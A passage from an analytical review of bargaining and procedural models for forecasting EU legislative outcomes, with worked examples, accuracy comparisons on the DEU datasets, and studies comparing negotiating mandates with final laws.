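In the record-keeping dispute, the Council's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, the Commission's is 0.10 and Parliament's is 0.18. The weighted positions add up to 2.40 + 1.20 + 4.32 = 7.92. Dividing by the total weight of 0.68 gives about 11.6 months.

Jan van den Bos introduced the model in 1991 to reflect the pressure in the Council to find solutions acceptable to everyone. It predicts a weighted average of the starting positions, and needs no reference point or assumption about who proposes. Achen's argument matters because an average with no theory behind it would be hard to trust on a new kind of law. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006), in *Evidence with insight*, summarise Achen as showing that if losses are quadratic and failure to agree is much worse than any likely deal, the weighted average is approximately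 the Nash solution.

The reasoning takes a few lines. Suppose that failure to agree would cost every actor the same large amount, D. An actor at position y with salience s loses s(x − y)² from a deal at x, so its gain over failure is D − s(x − y)². Taking the logarithm turns the Nash product into a sum without changing which x is best:

sum of p × ln(D − s(x − y)²)

When D is large compared with the losses, ln(D − L) is close to ln D − L/D. Maximising the sum is then approximately the same as minimising the sum of p × s × (x − y)², and the x that minimises it is the average of the positions y, weighted by power times salience.

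In the record-keeping example, the Nash solution gets closer to the compromise model's 11.6 months as D grows. Parliament's loss from accepting the Council's 6 months would be 0.6 × 18², or about 194. If D, everyone's loss from failure, were 200, just above that, the Nash solution would be 12.7 months. It is 11.9 months when D is 1,000 and 11.7 when D is 10,000.

The assumption makes sense if the dispute is one of hundreds in a bill that all sides want, because refusing to settle it could block the whole law. It is harder to defend if the negotiators can drop the clause. Failing to agree would then mean losing only the difference between a deal and the existing national rules, and the Nash solution would be 7.6 or 6.9 months rather than nearly 12.

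Whether salience affects the result also depends on this choice. When the reference point is a number of months, greater salience multiplies an actor's gain by the same factor at every x, so the Nash solution does not change. In Achen's version, an actor loses the same amount if talks fail, however much it cares about record-keeping, so salience affects the result. The table below changes one assumption at a time. In the procedural column, the Commission makes the offer. The Nash column uses quadratic losses and measures gains from the existing rules.

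| Change to the example | Compromise | Procedural | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; no law means 0 months | 11.6 | 12 | 7.6 |
| No law means 3 months | 11.6 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Council's salience falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 14.0 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Council and Parliament each have power 0.4 | 13.5 | 12 | 8.1 |
| Council wants 8 months | 12.8 | 12 | 9.8 |
| Commission wants 10 months | 11.4 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Parliament wants 36 months | 14.8 | 12 | 7.6 |

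Parliament's demand has little effect on the forecast except in the compromise model. The procedural forecast depends on the reference point and the Commission's position, and on the Council's position only when the Council's limit is lower than what the Commission wants.

The compromise forecast also depends on how power is measured. It is 10.5 months with Arregui Moreno's scores of 100, 45 and 0 for the Council, Parliament and the Commission, and 12.8 months with the experts' scores of 100, 87 and 95.

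Theorists also disagree about the effect of salience. The compromise model assumes that an actor who cares more about an issue gets more of what it wants. Schneider, Finke and Bailer point to a tradition in bargaining theory that assumes the opposite, because a negotiator who badly wants a deal will concede more to get it. Both could be right, since an actor may hold out over the number of months if it cares about that, but concede more if it cares about having a law at all.

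One argument for the compromise model in the EU is that governments are used to seeking agreement. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén argue that governments usually look for unanimity even when a majority would be enough, and that alliances change from issue to issue. Governments therefore have reason not to ignore one that is on the losing side, because they may need its support later. The next section covers tests of how well the model works in practice.

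### Trading issues

A bill usually contains several disputes, and actors can give way on one in return for support on another. The exchange model, by Frans Stokman and Reinier van Oosten, simulates such trades. In the model, two actors can trade if they are on opposite sides of the compromise forecast on both issues and differ in which issue matters more to them. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson tested the model in a chapter of *The European Union Decides*.

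Suppose the record-keeping bill also sets a maximum fine, as a percentage of a company's turnover. The Council wants 1%, the Commission 3% and Parliament 5%. The fine matters little to the Council (salience 0.2) but a lot to Parliament (0.9), and the Commission's salience is again 0.5. The compromise forecast is 3.7%.

The Council can now support Parliament's 5% fine if Parliament moves towards the Council on record-keeping. The predicted trade gives both partners the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. The Council moves to 5%, and Parliament drops from 24 months to about 12.6. Applying the compromise formula to the new positions gives 8.6 months and a fine of 4.6%. Treating the two issues separately would have given a forecast of 11.6 months and 3.7%.

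This trade hurts the Commission, because both results move away from its positions of 12 months and 3%. Dijkstra, Van Assen and Stokman (2008), in *Outcomes of Collective Decisions With Externalities Predicted*, argue that such side effects should discourage deals in a system that values consensus. They built a version of the model in which groups of actors trade only if the trade harms no other actor. This version changed the compromise forecast on 8 of 148 issues, so trades that harm nobody seem to be rare. When they ruled out only trades that harm members of the trading groups, the forecast changed on 65 issues.

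*Exchanging and voting in the Council* (König and Proksch, 2006) combines trading with a procedural model. In the combined model, member states trade knowing how a formal vote would turn out.

### Challenging opponents

The challenge model of political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita assumes that actors push one another to change position. They initially expect the outcome to be the weighted median, the position with no more than half of the total weight on either side. In the record-keeping dispute, the Council has 0.40 of a total weight of 0.68, so the median is its position, 6 months.

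Each actor then decides whether to challenge each of the others. The probability that an opponent resists is the opponent's salience, s, and the probability that the challenger wins a contest is P. The expected value of a challenge is

s × (P × gain − (1 − P) × loss) + (1 − s) × gain

minus what the challenger expects if it does nothing.

Suppose winning is worth +1, losing −1 and doing nothing 0, and the Commission stays out. The Council's chance of beating Parliament is then 0.40 out of 0.58, or 69%. Since Parliament resists with probability 0.6, challenging it is worth about +0.63 to the Council. A challenge by Parliament would be worth about −0.10 to Parliament, because the Council is stronger and more likely to resist, so only the Council makes a challenge. Parliament may give in, move part of the way or resist, and the process repeats until the positions settle. The forecast is the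 weighted median of the final positions. If nobody can move the Council, the forecast remains 6 months.

The full model also estimates how willing each actor is to take risks, which can greatly change the forecast. In Arregui Moreno's fishing case, the weighted median on the scrapping rule was 0 (the existing rule), which was also the final outcome. But the full model treats actors far from the expected outcome as willing to take risks. In its simulation, the Commission, the UK, Denmark and Austria broke up the majority for the existing rule, and the forecast rose to 64.

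The other dispute in that law was how strictly to tie the subsidies to limits on national fleets. The Commission cared more about this link (90) than about the scrapping rule (60), while France cared more about the scrapping rule (75) than about the link (50). In the exchange model, the Commission therefore moved its position on scrapping from 90 to 73, and France moved its position on the link from 40 to 100. The table shows the forecasts after all the simulated trades and challenges.

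| | Scrapping rule | Link to fleet limits |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise model | 36 | 68 |
| Exchange model | 21 | 86 |
| Challenge model | 64 | 65 |
| Outcome | 0 | 70 |

The exchange and challenge forecasts on scrapping differ by 43 points, which shows how much the assumed type of bargaining matters, but one law is not enough to tell which model is best.

### What a committee vote leaves unknown

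When a committee adopts its report, a forecaster learns Parliament's likely position. The models need more than that.

The Council's position may already be public, as it was for the AI Act. If the Council has not adopted a general approach, the forecaster has to guess its position, which matters for every family of models.

Salience is much harder to find out. A roll call shows that a member supports a text, but not which articles the member would give up first. Without information on salience, the compromise model is imprecise. If each institution's salience in the record-keeping dispute could be anything from 0.2 to 1, the forecast could be anywhere from 8.2 to 18.8 months, while the positions span 6 to 24. A forecaster could average the three positions, which gives 14 months, but this assumes that power and salience don't matter.

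The reference point, the outcome if negotiations fail, depends on what existing national and EU law require, so finding it takes legal research. The forecaster also has to decide whether failure means losing one clause or the whole bill. In the procedural and Nash models, this choice can matter more than anything in the committee's report.

Committees also vote on a bill piece by piece, whereas negotiators can trade across it. A reader can guess which issues might be linked from a list of the institutions' disagreements, but ten disputed issues make 45 possible pairs. The exchange model can rank the possible trades, but it needs salience scores for all ten issues. These gaps will matter in applying the models to the AI Act's rules on facial recognition.

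### Exaggerated opening positions

These predictions assume that the starting positions are sincere. Arregui Moreno quotes a July 2000 interview about a directive on chocolate, in which an official told researchers that it was not unusual for actors to start far apart and that "at the start of the negotiations, the positions tend to be more extreme." Bicchi finds that Parliament seems to position itself strategically for the trilogues, which suggests that mandates may not be sincere either.

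If the institutions actually decided by the compromise model, one could gain by exaggerating its position. Suppose Parliament really wants 18 months. If it asks for 18, the forecast is 10.1 months. If it asks for 24, the forecast is 11.6, and if it asks for 48, the forecast is exactly 18. The errors are larger when only one side exaggerates, because they partly cancel when both do. If the Council really wanted 8 months and Parliament 18, the forecast from their true positions would be 11.2, close to the 11.6 from their stated positions of 6 and 24.

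The procedural model is less sensitive to exaggeration by Parliament, which would accept the Commission's 12 months whether it wanted 18 or 48. But the model is very sensitive to a bluff by the Council. If the Council pretends to want 5 months instead of 6, the most it appears willing to accept falls from 12 to 10, and so does the forecast.

Defenders of bargaining models reply that the models don't require opening positions to stay fixed. The exchange model distinguishes what an actor wants from the position it ends up supporting, and the challenge model lets actors change position in every round. Bueno de Mesquita's model also treats an actor's stated position as already a strategic trade-off between what the actor most wants and what it expects to get.

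The exchange model uses opening positions to estimate how much an actor loses by each concession, so an exaggerated position can distort the result. In the trade over fines, Parliament gave up about 11 months of record-keeping, from 24 to 12.6. If it had really wanted 18, more than half of that concession was no real loss, and the Council gave too much in return. The challenge model avoids this problem by assuming that actors have already allowed for what is achievable. That may be true of an experienced government, but it is a strong assumption about a parliamentary mandate that several political groups wrote together.

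Researchers can reduce the problem by asking insiders what each actor really wanted. It matters which stage of the negotiations the insiders describe, though, and accounts of the same interviews differ on this. Arregui Moreno writes that the insiders described preferences immediately after the Commission's proposal, while Schneider, Finke and Bailer write that the insiders described positions held shortly before the Council adopted its common position. By that later stage, governments may have dropped their least realistic demands, which would make the outcome easier to predict. A forecaster working from a committee vote has only the public position and would have to estimate from earlier laws how much of it Parliament usually gives up.

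## How accurate the bargaining models have been

Most published tests of bargaining models use the Decision-making in the European Union (DEU) datasets, which record what each actor wanted from a past law, how much it cared and what the law finally required. The series began with the 66 proposals in *The European Union Decides*. In these tests, averages of the actors' positions have usually been more accurate than more elaborate models, but their typical error is still large, at around a fifth to a quarter of the distance between the most extreme positions.

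### Interviews with officials

The DEU researchers rely on interviews because the Council publishes little about what each government wanted. Bicchi and Arregui (2025) explain in *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* that governments rarely vote against a law in public, even if they opposed parts of it, and that official documents are mostly useful for studying procedure. For each proposal, officials who know the negotiations name the most disputed issues. They then score each actor's position, the issue's salience to that actor, any existing rule and the outcome from 0 to 100.

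The first dataset, which had 162 issues, has grown twice. Thomson's *Resolving controversy in the European Union* used a version with 331 issues in 125 proposals from 1999 to 2009. *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (2022) describes the third version, for which Arregui and Perarnaud added 16 randomly selected proposals. This version has 363 issues in 141 proposals, the latest of which became law in 2019, and draws on 494 interviews. Each version includes the one before it, so retesting a result on a later version gives only partly new evidence.

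These versions treat Parliament as a single actor. *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2026) instead records what Parliament's political groups, the Commission and the Council wanted on 113 issues from the 2019 to 2024 term, using interviews with 119 experts. The EU adopted the AI Act in that term, but the model comparisons below all use older laws.

Researchers check interviewees' answers against documents and other interviews, but they can't attach a margin of error to the answers, as the 2025 review points out. An actor recorded at 40 might have been at 30 or 55, and this uncertainty later became the main point of dispute about the tests.

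### Results on the first dataset

Achen, in *Evaluating political decision-making models* (2006), compared the models from *The European Union Decides* on the same issues. The compromise model, which averages positions weighted by power and salience, was the most accurate. Golub, in *Power in the European Union* (2020), reports that its forecasts typically missed by 17 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the voting rule and procedure. In the record-keeping dispute, where positions ranged from 6 to 24 months, that would be an error of three to five months.

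Golub calls these errors "huge". His figures give an average error of 22.9 points over all 162 issues. Always forecasting 50 would probably have done worse, with an average error of about 30. It would miss by 50 on the 33 issues with only two possible positions if one side won outright, and by about 25 on the others if the outcomes were evenly spread.

However, the plain mean of the actors' positions was as accurate as the compromise model. Golub considers this a failure of the model, because one with data on power and salience should beat a rule that ignores both. For a forecaster it is partly good news, since salience is the hardest input to find and leaving it out seems to reduce accuracy very little.

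The plain mean in these tests covers 17 actors, 15 of them governments, so it mostly reflects the Council, and Parliament counts for only a seventeenth. If all 15 governments had wanted 6 months of record-keeping, the Commission 12 and Parliament 24, the mean would be 7.4 months. Averaging the three institutions' texts would give 14 months. The tests support an average close to 7.4 and provide no evidence for weighting the three institutions equally.

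In their summary of the project's results, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén rank pure bargaining models as the most accurate and purely procedural models as the least. Models that mix the two generally did worse the more procedure they included. One mixed model, which applies the compromise formula only to the members of the most likely winning coalition, was among the better ones. Two other mixed models, including the one in which governments trade before a formal vote, had high average errors.

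They attribute the ranking to governments' habit of seeking unanimity, whereas procedural models assume that each actor takes everything the rules allow on every issue. Alliances also shift so much that a single dimension, such as left-right, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the actors' positions.

The exchange model was no more accurate than the compromise model. The researchers think this is mainly because the predicted trades would harm actors outside the deal about twice as much as they would help them.

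The challenge model did only slightly better than the procedural ones. In a smaller test by Bueno de Mesquita and Stokman in 1994, it had matched or slightly outperformed the compromise model, but Schneider and his co-authors attributed that result to luck. Bueno de Mesquita has since replaced it with the model in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, which beat its competitors in most tests on EU data, even though one critical variable hardly varied in those data. The new model did best on issues where actors were likely to compete and pressure one another, which are probably less common in EU lawmaking than in foreign policy. Unlike the older models, it also gives a confidence interval for each forecast.

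### Small errors or exact hits

Schneider, Finke and Bailer compared versions of the Nash bargaining solution on the same 66 decisions. The version that includes salience had the lowest errors. Versions that include the actors' power had higher errors on average, but gave relatively precise point forecasts.

These two results are compatible. Suppose one method misses by 20 points on each of ten issues, and another is exactly right on seven but misses by 80 on the other three. The first has the lower average error (20 points against 24), even though it never predicts an outcome exactly. Averages behave like the first method because they usually fall between the options negotiators consider.

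Which method is more useful depends on what is being forecast. For a number such as a fine or a deadline, a forecast that is slightly off is still informative. But a prohibition is either in the law or not, so a forecast of 60 on a scale from 0 (no ban) to 100 (ban) matches neither outcome and has to be converted into a probability. Forecasters could do this by checking how often past issues with a forecast near 60 ended at 100, but the published comparisons measure only how far forecasts were from the outcome and how often they matched it exactly.

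### How much power each institution has

Insiders disagree about how powerful each institution is. Golub reports that 18 of them rated the institutions' power under codecision, the former name of the ordinary legislative procedure, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scores ranged from 44 to 100 for Parliament and from 22 to 100 for the Commission.

Thomson and Hosli (2006), in *Who Has Power in the EU?*, tested two views held by practitioners. One gives most of the power to the Council, and the other gives a large share to the Commission and Parliament. They weighted the institutions according to each view in the same bargaining model and compared its forecasts on the 162 issues. The forecasts were significantly more accurate when the Council had most of the power.

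They also tried 1,681 combinations of weights for the two institutions to find the best fit. Accounts of this line of research differ. Slapin writes in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* (2014) that Thomson's estimates give the Commission and Parliament at most 30% of the Council's influence, and often between 3% and 15%. Golub writes that the 2006 search favoured giving Parliament more power than its formal voting score of 45, compared with 100 for the Council.

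Golub went further and let the weights of all 17 actors vary. Checking every combination at the same increments Thomson and Hosli used would take the fastest supercomputer nearly 100,000 years, so he used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with 100 sets of weights and scores each one by its average forecast error. It drops the worst sets, combines the better ones, changes a few weights at random and repeats this until the error stops falling. He ran it once allowing any weight from 0 to 100, and once with each actor's weight limited to the range experts had given for it.

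| Procedure and Council voting rule | Issues | Error with formal weights | Error with weights in the experts' range | Error with best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, qualified majority | 55 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Consultation, unanimity | 39 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Codecision, qualified majority | 56 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| Codecision, unanimity | 12 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |
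| All issues (weighted average) | 162 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 16.7 |

Under consultation, Parliament only gives an opinion, which the Council can ignore. The AI Act went through the procedure in the third row, where the formal weights are least accurate.

The last two columns overstate how accurate a forecaster could be, because the algorithm chose the weights to fit the same outcomes that Golub used to measure the error. With 17 weights and only 12 issues in the fourth row, a close fit is easy to get and is weak evidence of forecasting accuracy. A fair test would estimate the weights on some laws and measure the error on others, as Kristof and colleagues did with their amendment model.

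Some of the best-fitting weights are also hard to believe. For codecision with qualified majority voting, Sweden's weight is 100, Ireland's is 95 and Finland's is 83, while France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom have zero. Under consultation, Ireland has no power. Golub checked whether extreme positions, the number of issues on which a state took a position, or the Council presidency could explain which states had high weights, but none explained it well. He concludes that the compromise model or the data may be flawed.

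The limited version is more plausible. For the same procedure, it gives Parliament a weight of 100, the Commission 50 and the 15 governments a total of 365. Parliament's weight is therefore 27% of the governments' total, compared with 45% under the formal weights and 8% in the unrestricted search. Like Thomson and Hosli's comparison, both of Golub's estimates suggest a forecast nearer the Council's position than the formal rules imply.

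Within the Council, the number of votes a state has seems to matter little. Golub cites a series of studies in which states with more votes did no better than those with fewer at getting outcomes close to their positions, and sometimes did worse. Denmark and Finland both did better than France. A forecaster who knows the governments' positions but not their influence could treat them as equally influential without losing much accuracy.

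### Budget rules and the cost of failure

In a separate test, political scientists compared two procedural models with five bargaining models on 35 disputed issues from the reforms of the EU's rules on national budgets and deficits between 1997 and 2013. They worked out the actors' starting positions from sources that included early Council documents, and rated an issue as more salient to an actor that had made a special effort to record its view.

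The researchers thought that using the existing rule on each issue as the reference point understated the cost of failure. In 1997, a failed reform would probably have kept some countries out of the euro area, and during the debt crisis it would have delayed bailouts. They therefore tried a second version of the procedural model, in which nobody can hold out for the existing rule. Its forecast is the Commission's preferred option within the range set by the governments whose consent the law needs and, where relevant, the Parliament. They changed the Nash solution in a similar way.

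| Forecast | Average error on 35 issues |
|---|---|
| Compromise model | 18.5 |
| Procedural model, failure costly | 20.0 |
| Plain mean | 20.3 |
| Nash solution, failure costly | 20.7 |
| Option that minimises the worst-off actor's loss | 30.7 |
| Procedural model, existing rule as reference point | 31.4 |
| Nash solution, existing rule as reference point | 47.9 |
| No change to the existing rule | 59.3 |

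The first four models are too close to rank on only 35 issues, but the two that use the existing rule did much worse. They predicted far too little reform, averaging 34 and 31 points when the average outcome was 59.

This result makes procedural models look better than they did in 2006. The procedural model with costly failure came closer to the outcome than the compromise model on 18 of the 35 issues, did worse on 11 and tied on six. The procedural model's average error was higher because its misses were larger. If earlier researchers also set the cost of failure too low, as these researchers suspect, then part of the procedural models' poor record is due to the reference point, not the idea that rules matter.

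The budget laws were unusual, though, because failure to pass them could have threatened the euro area. The existing rule may be a better guide for laws the institutions could do without.

The ordinary legislative procedure was the hardest to forecast here too. The average error across all the models was 30.8 points, compared with 24.1 under consultation with qualified majority voting and 20.1 under unanimity, although the researchers warn that there are few cases of each. The compromise model was the most accurate under the ordinary procedure. Governments that were 41 points closer to Parliament under that procedure got outcomes about 27 points closer to what they wanted, while being close to Parliament made no clear difference under the other procedures.

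### Whether imprecise data favour averages

Slapin argues that the tests were biased towards averages, because errors in the recorded positions affect the models differently. Suppose that the existing rule is at 0, the Council wants 20 and Parliament wants 80. If Parliament can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it proposes 40, which the Council likes as much as 0. Now suppose an interviewee places the Council at 25. This 5-point error raises the procedural forecast by 10 points, from 40 to 50, but raises the mean of the two positions by only 2.5 points, from 50 to 52.5.

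Slapin tested the argument on invented data, so that he knew which model was true. Two actors bargained over 150 issues, and the outcome always followed the take-it-or-leave-it rule. He then added random errors to the positions and outcomes and used a regression to see whether the procedural forecast or the Nash solution explained the results better. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, the regression always identified the right model. It did so in 77% of runs at 4 points and in fewer than 2% at 8 points. Slapin considers 8 points about the least error to expect in the DEU data.

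In a second simulation, Slapin gave Parliament and a Council of seven governments equal power and again added errors of 8 points. Averaging the seven governments' positions cancelled much of the error, so the Council's recorded position was off by only 2.4 points, while Parliament's was off by 6.4. The regression wrongly found the Council to be stronger in 92% of runs. When he applied a standard correction for measurement error to the real data, the estimated influence of Parliament and the Commission roughly doubled.

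Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, accept that the data contain errors but reject Slapin's conclusion. They argue that it depends on an unrealistic assumption about how the actors' preferences are distributed. In Slapin's first simulation, one actor's position always lies between 0 and 60 and the other's between 40 and 100. Using simulated preferences closer to those in the real data, they found that a procedural model, if true, would have made the most accurate forecasts even with large errors in the data. They still advise against discarding procedural models.

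In the budget study, randomly changing some of the recorded positions moved the procedural models' errors by 5.5 points on average and the bargaining models' by 1.1. With enough random noise, the procedural model with costly failure dropped from second place to third from last. Slapin is therefore right that procedural models are more fragile, but this does not show that the original ranking was wrong, and the reply gives a good reason to think it was not.

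The first part of the dispute matters less for forecasting than for explaining how the EU works. A forecaster's estimates of the positions contain errors too, so a method that tolerates them is preferable even if another describes the negotiations better. Junge and Koenig (2007) also conclude that researchers should take more care over the actors' preferences.

Slapin's second point matters more in practice because it affects how close a forecast should be to Parliament's position. In the record-keeping example, doubling Parliament's weight moves the compromise forecast from 11.6 to 14.2 months. The estimates that give Parliament less than a third of the Council's power could be too low for the reason he gives, though nobody can say by how much without knowing the size of the errors. The error may be smaller for a forecaster who takes Parliament's position from a published mandate, as long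 as the mandate reflects what Parliament actually wants.

### Hindsight and selection

All these tests use finished negotiations, which probably makes the models seem more accurate than they would be in use. In the DEU interviews, the same informants supplied the starting positions and the outcome. An official who knows how a dispute ended may remember the opening positions as closer to the result than they were, or may define the scale around the options that turned out to matter. Either would reduce the measured error without improving the models' forecasts.

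The informants also chose the most controversial issues, so undisputed passages cannot inflate the scores. But a forecaster has to guess in advance which differences between the texts will become disputes. Negotiators may drop a demand early or invent a solution late, and neither case fits easily on a scale between the known positions.

Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén also point out that the first dataset includes only proposals on which the institutions reached a decision, not those that the Commission withdrew or the governments shelved. Bargaining is likely to look more consensual among decided proposals, which may explain some of the compromise model's lead. This selection is less of a problem for someone who assumes that a law will pass.

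The tests also used interviewees' accounts of what Parliament wanted, whereas a forecaster has only its mandate, which may be exaggerated. The main baselines were the mean of the positions and, in the budget study, the existing rule. The comparisons did not include the simplest forecasting rules for the ordinary procedure, such as predicting that the Council's wording will survive.

### Inputs from a language model

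Researchers and consultants have used bargaining models for real forecasts for decades, but the work of collecting data limits how often they can do it. An issue with 20 or more actors and four inputs for each (influence, position, salience and flexibility) needs at least 80 numbers, and few experts know enough to supply them.

In *Expert- And LLM-Generated Data Inputs for the Prediction of Public Policies*, Sprinz and Zolotov tested whether a large language model could supply the inputs for a bargaining model. They studied the German government's payments to forest owners for environmental services, a scheme due to expire in 2026. They asked whether its scope would change, whether its conditions would become stricter, and whether it would start paying for results instead of actions. In autumn 2025, before formal negotiations began, they collected one set of inputs from human experts and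 had the language model extract another from documents on the internet. They entered both into the Predictioneer's Game, Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model.

The forecasts were nearly identical on two of the three issues and 10 points apart on the third. The Predictioneer's Game always produces the same forecast from the same inputs, so the whole difference came from the data. Ten points is less than half the compromise model's average error on the 162 DEU issues, so replacing the experts may add less error than the bargaining model already has.

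The comparison covers only three issues from one national scheme, which is a very small sample, and it measures agreement between forecasts rather than their accuracy. The experts and the language model can make similar forecasts that are both wrong, particularly if they relied on the same public documents. The comparison has one advantage over the DEU tests, which is that nobody involved could know the outcome.

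Forecasting an EU law would take more data. The 27 governments, the Commission and Parliament make 29 actors, and at four inputs each, that is 116 inputs for each disputed issue. Most governments' positions are not public. A test on a past law would also have to exclude documents and language models that date from after the deal.

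## What comparing drafts with final laws shows

Tests of the bargaining models rely on officials' memories of a negotiation. Drafts and final laws are a more direct record, and political scientists have compared them in two ways. Some use software to count the words that differ between an earlier text and the final law, which is fast enough to cover hundreds of laws. Others check whether each of Parliament's amendments became law, which is slower but shows which demands succeeded.

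### Where a law's words first appeared

In *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, Laloux and Delreux traced the origin of the words in 278 laws that Parliament and the Council negotiated and adopted between December 2012 and December 2018. Their program first removes punctuation and very common words such as "the", and shortens the other words to their stems, so that "conformed" counts as the same word as "conform". It then sets aside the words of the final law that already appear in the Commission's proposal and searches Parliament's and the Council's mandates for the rest. Any word found in neither mandate must have entered the text in the trilogues.

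On average, the Commission's proposal supplied about 62% of a law's words. Another 24% appeared in both mandates, 6% only in Parliament's and 3% only in the Council's, and the trilogues added 4%. These shares are preliminary because they come from a conference draft. Laloux and Delreux later published a version covering 219 laws, in which they again found that most text came from the Commission and little from the trilogues, and that the Commission's share was smaller when the institutions disagreed more.

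The shares vary by subject. In laws on regional development, 81% of the words came from the Commission and almost none from the trilogues. In employment laws, the Commission supplied 53% and the trilogues 9%. Directives, which member states must write into national law, kept less of the Commission's text than regulations and decisions did. The AI Act is a regulation, but it was contested, so the average may overstate how much of the Commission's text a forecaster should have expected to survive.

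Much of the 62% is probably wording that nobody disputed, which makes the simple rule that the Commission's text will survive look more accurate than it is. Undisputed laws similarly distort comparisons between laws. In *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, Laloux measured how much 1,192 proposals changed between 1999 and 2016. When he grouped laws that needed no negotiation with those that went through the formal readings, trilogues seemed to produce more changes. The effect disappeared once he put the undisputed laws, 19% of the total, in a separate category.

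The most useful figure for forecasting may be the 24% that appeared in both mandates. Wording that Parliament and the Council have each adopted has a clear route into the law, and it accounts for far more of the final text than wording that only one of them adopted. Laloux and Delreux suggest that the Council usually adopts its mandate after Parliament and copies in the amendments it can accept, which would mean that some of this overlap comes from Parliament.

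These shares measure how much of the final law came from each institution, not how much of each institution's wording survived. If Parliament adds 3,000 words to a proposal and 600 of them end up in a final law of 10,000 words, its share is 6%, although negotiators dropped 80% of what it added. Its share would also be 6% if it had added only 600 words and kept them all. The method also doesn't count successful deletions, which leave no words behind. Laloux and Delreux think this is one reason why the Council's share is so small, since governments often want to remove parts of a proposal.

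### How far negotiators move from their mandates

*How much do agents in trilogues deviate from their principals' instructions?* (Laloux and Delreux, 2018) compares the negotiating mandates of Parliament and the Council with the deals that followed. It covers all 111 laws from December 2012 to 2016 that the two institutions settled in informal talks, with a mandate on each side, and adopted at first reading. It uses DocuToads, a program that finds the smallest number of edits (inserting, deleting, replacing or moving words) needed to turn one text into another.

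Two different mandates cannot both become law, so some movement is unavoidable. Laloux and Delreux assume that each side has to cover half the distance between the mandates, and count only the movement beyond that. They then divide by the length of the mandate so that long and short laws are comparable:

deviation = (edits from mandate to deal − half the edits between the two mandates) ÷ words in the mandate

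For example, suppose Parliament's mandate has 10,000 words, turning it into the deal takes 4,000 edits, and the two mandates are 5,000 edits apart. Parliament's negotiators then score (4,000 − 2,500) ÷ 10,000 = 0.15. A score of 0 would mean they moved exactly halfway, and a negative score would mean they moved less than halfway.

If negotiators had settled every disagreement by choosing either Parliament's wording or the Council's, the Council's mandate would differ from the deal by the remaining 1,000 edits. With a mandate of the same length, the Council's presidency would score −0.15, and the two scores would cancel out.

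In practice both sides usually have positive scores. Rapporteurs averaged 0.40 and presidencies 0.21, and only 10 of the 222 scores were zero or lower. At those averages, the deal in the example would be 6,500 edits from Parliament's mandate and 4,600 from the Council's, even though the mandates are only 5,000 edits apart. Many of the changes in these deals must therefore have appeared in neither mandate.

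This is compatible with the finding that trilogues add only 4% of a law's words, because the two methods count different things. The word-origin method checks whether a word occurs in an earlier text, so a new sentence made of familiar words counts as old. The edit count includes moved and deleted words, so a passage that negotiators delete from both mandates increases the law's distance from each without adding a word to the law. For a forecaster, the higher edit count means that agreement between the mandates makes a passage more likely to survive but does not guarantee it.

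Laloux and Delreux offer two reasons why rapporteurs move further than presidencies. First, the Council usually settles its mandate after seeing Parliament's, so it can give its negotiator more precise instructions. Second, a deal is easier to reject in the Council, where a minority of governments can block it, than in Parliament, where rejection takes a majority. Only the second reason clearly applies to the AI Act, because the Council adopted its general approach six months before Parliament adopted its mandate.

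The index's scores were consistent with three published case studies of negotiations, although three cases are a small test. Observers of the talks on animal testing had concluded that the rapporteur conceded far more than the presidency, and the scores were 0.50 and −0.03. Two laws in a railway package showed the same pattern. In a decision on the EU's carbon market, both sides had made several concessions, and the scores were 0.63 and 0.58.

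The score also depends on the amount of undisputed text. If the mandate in the example had 20,000 words and the same edits, the score would fall from 0.15 to 0.075. A long law can therefore have a low score despite a complete reversal on one article.

### Whether a large majority protects a mandate

In theory, when Parliament adopts its mandate by a wide margin, either more or less of it could survive in the final law. A united Parliament can credibly threaten to reject a deal that leaves out its main demands. But a rapporteur with a large majority can also concede more, because the deal can pass even if some supporters vote against it, while one with a narrow majority can tell the Council that any concession would lead Parliament to reject the deal.

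Laloux and Delreux expected rapporteurs with broad support to deviate more from the mandate. They measured support by the percentage of votes for the committee's report, or for the mandate in the nine cases where the plenary also voted on it. The correlation with deviation was −0.13 and not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Even if the correlation is real, the size of the majority would account for less than 2% of the variation in deviation. For the Council, they counted the governments' comments contesting points of the mandate, and the correlation between that count and deviation was −0.03.

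With only 111 laws, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The data are compatible with a true correlation between about −0.3 and +0.06. Most of that range is negative, meaning that more support goes with less deviation, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

That direction fits Kirpsza (2016), *The conditions for the success of the European Parliament's amendments*. He also measured unity by the share of committee members who voted for the report, and found that Parliament's demands were more likely to succeed when that share was higher. Both results can be right, because he counted only substantive demands that the Council contested, while the deviation index counts every edit. With a large majority, Parliament might win a few central demands while negotiators rewrite much of the rest. Kirpsza's data also include laws from before 2009 and some that never went to a trilogue.

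On this evidence, a wide margin justifies at most a small adjustment to the forecast in favour of Parliament's text. It is much better evidence that Parliament will approve the final deal.

Whether a rapporteur is stricter or more lenient than the committee seems to be an equally weak guide to the final law. Laloux used similar methods on 219 negotiations between 2012 and 2018 and found no significant link between how much negotiators disagreed with the institution they represented and how far they deviated from its position.

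### Following amendments one by one

Häge and Kaeding (2007), in *Reconsidering the European Parliament's Legislative Influence*, traced Parliament's amendments to two road transport directives that the Commission proposed on the same day in October 2003. The institutions settled the directive on driving licences in informal talks, while the directive on enforcing driving-time limits went all the way to the conciliation committee. The same parliamentary committee, Council working party and ministers dealt with both, so the comparison holds many factors constant.

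| What happened to Parliament's amendments | Driving licences (93 amendments) | Driving time (50 amendments) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in full | 24% | 12% |
| Largely adopted | 10% | 12% |
| Partly adopted | 11% | 22% |
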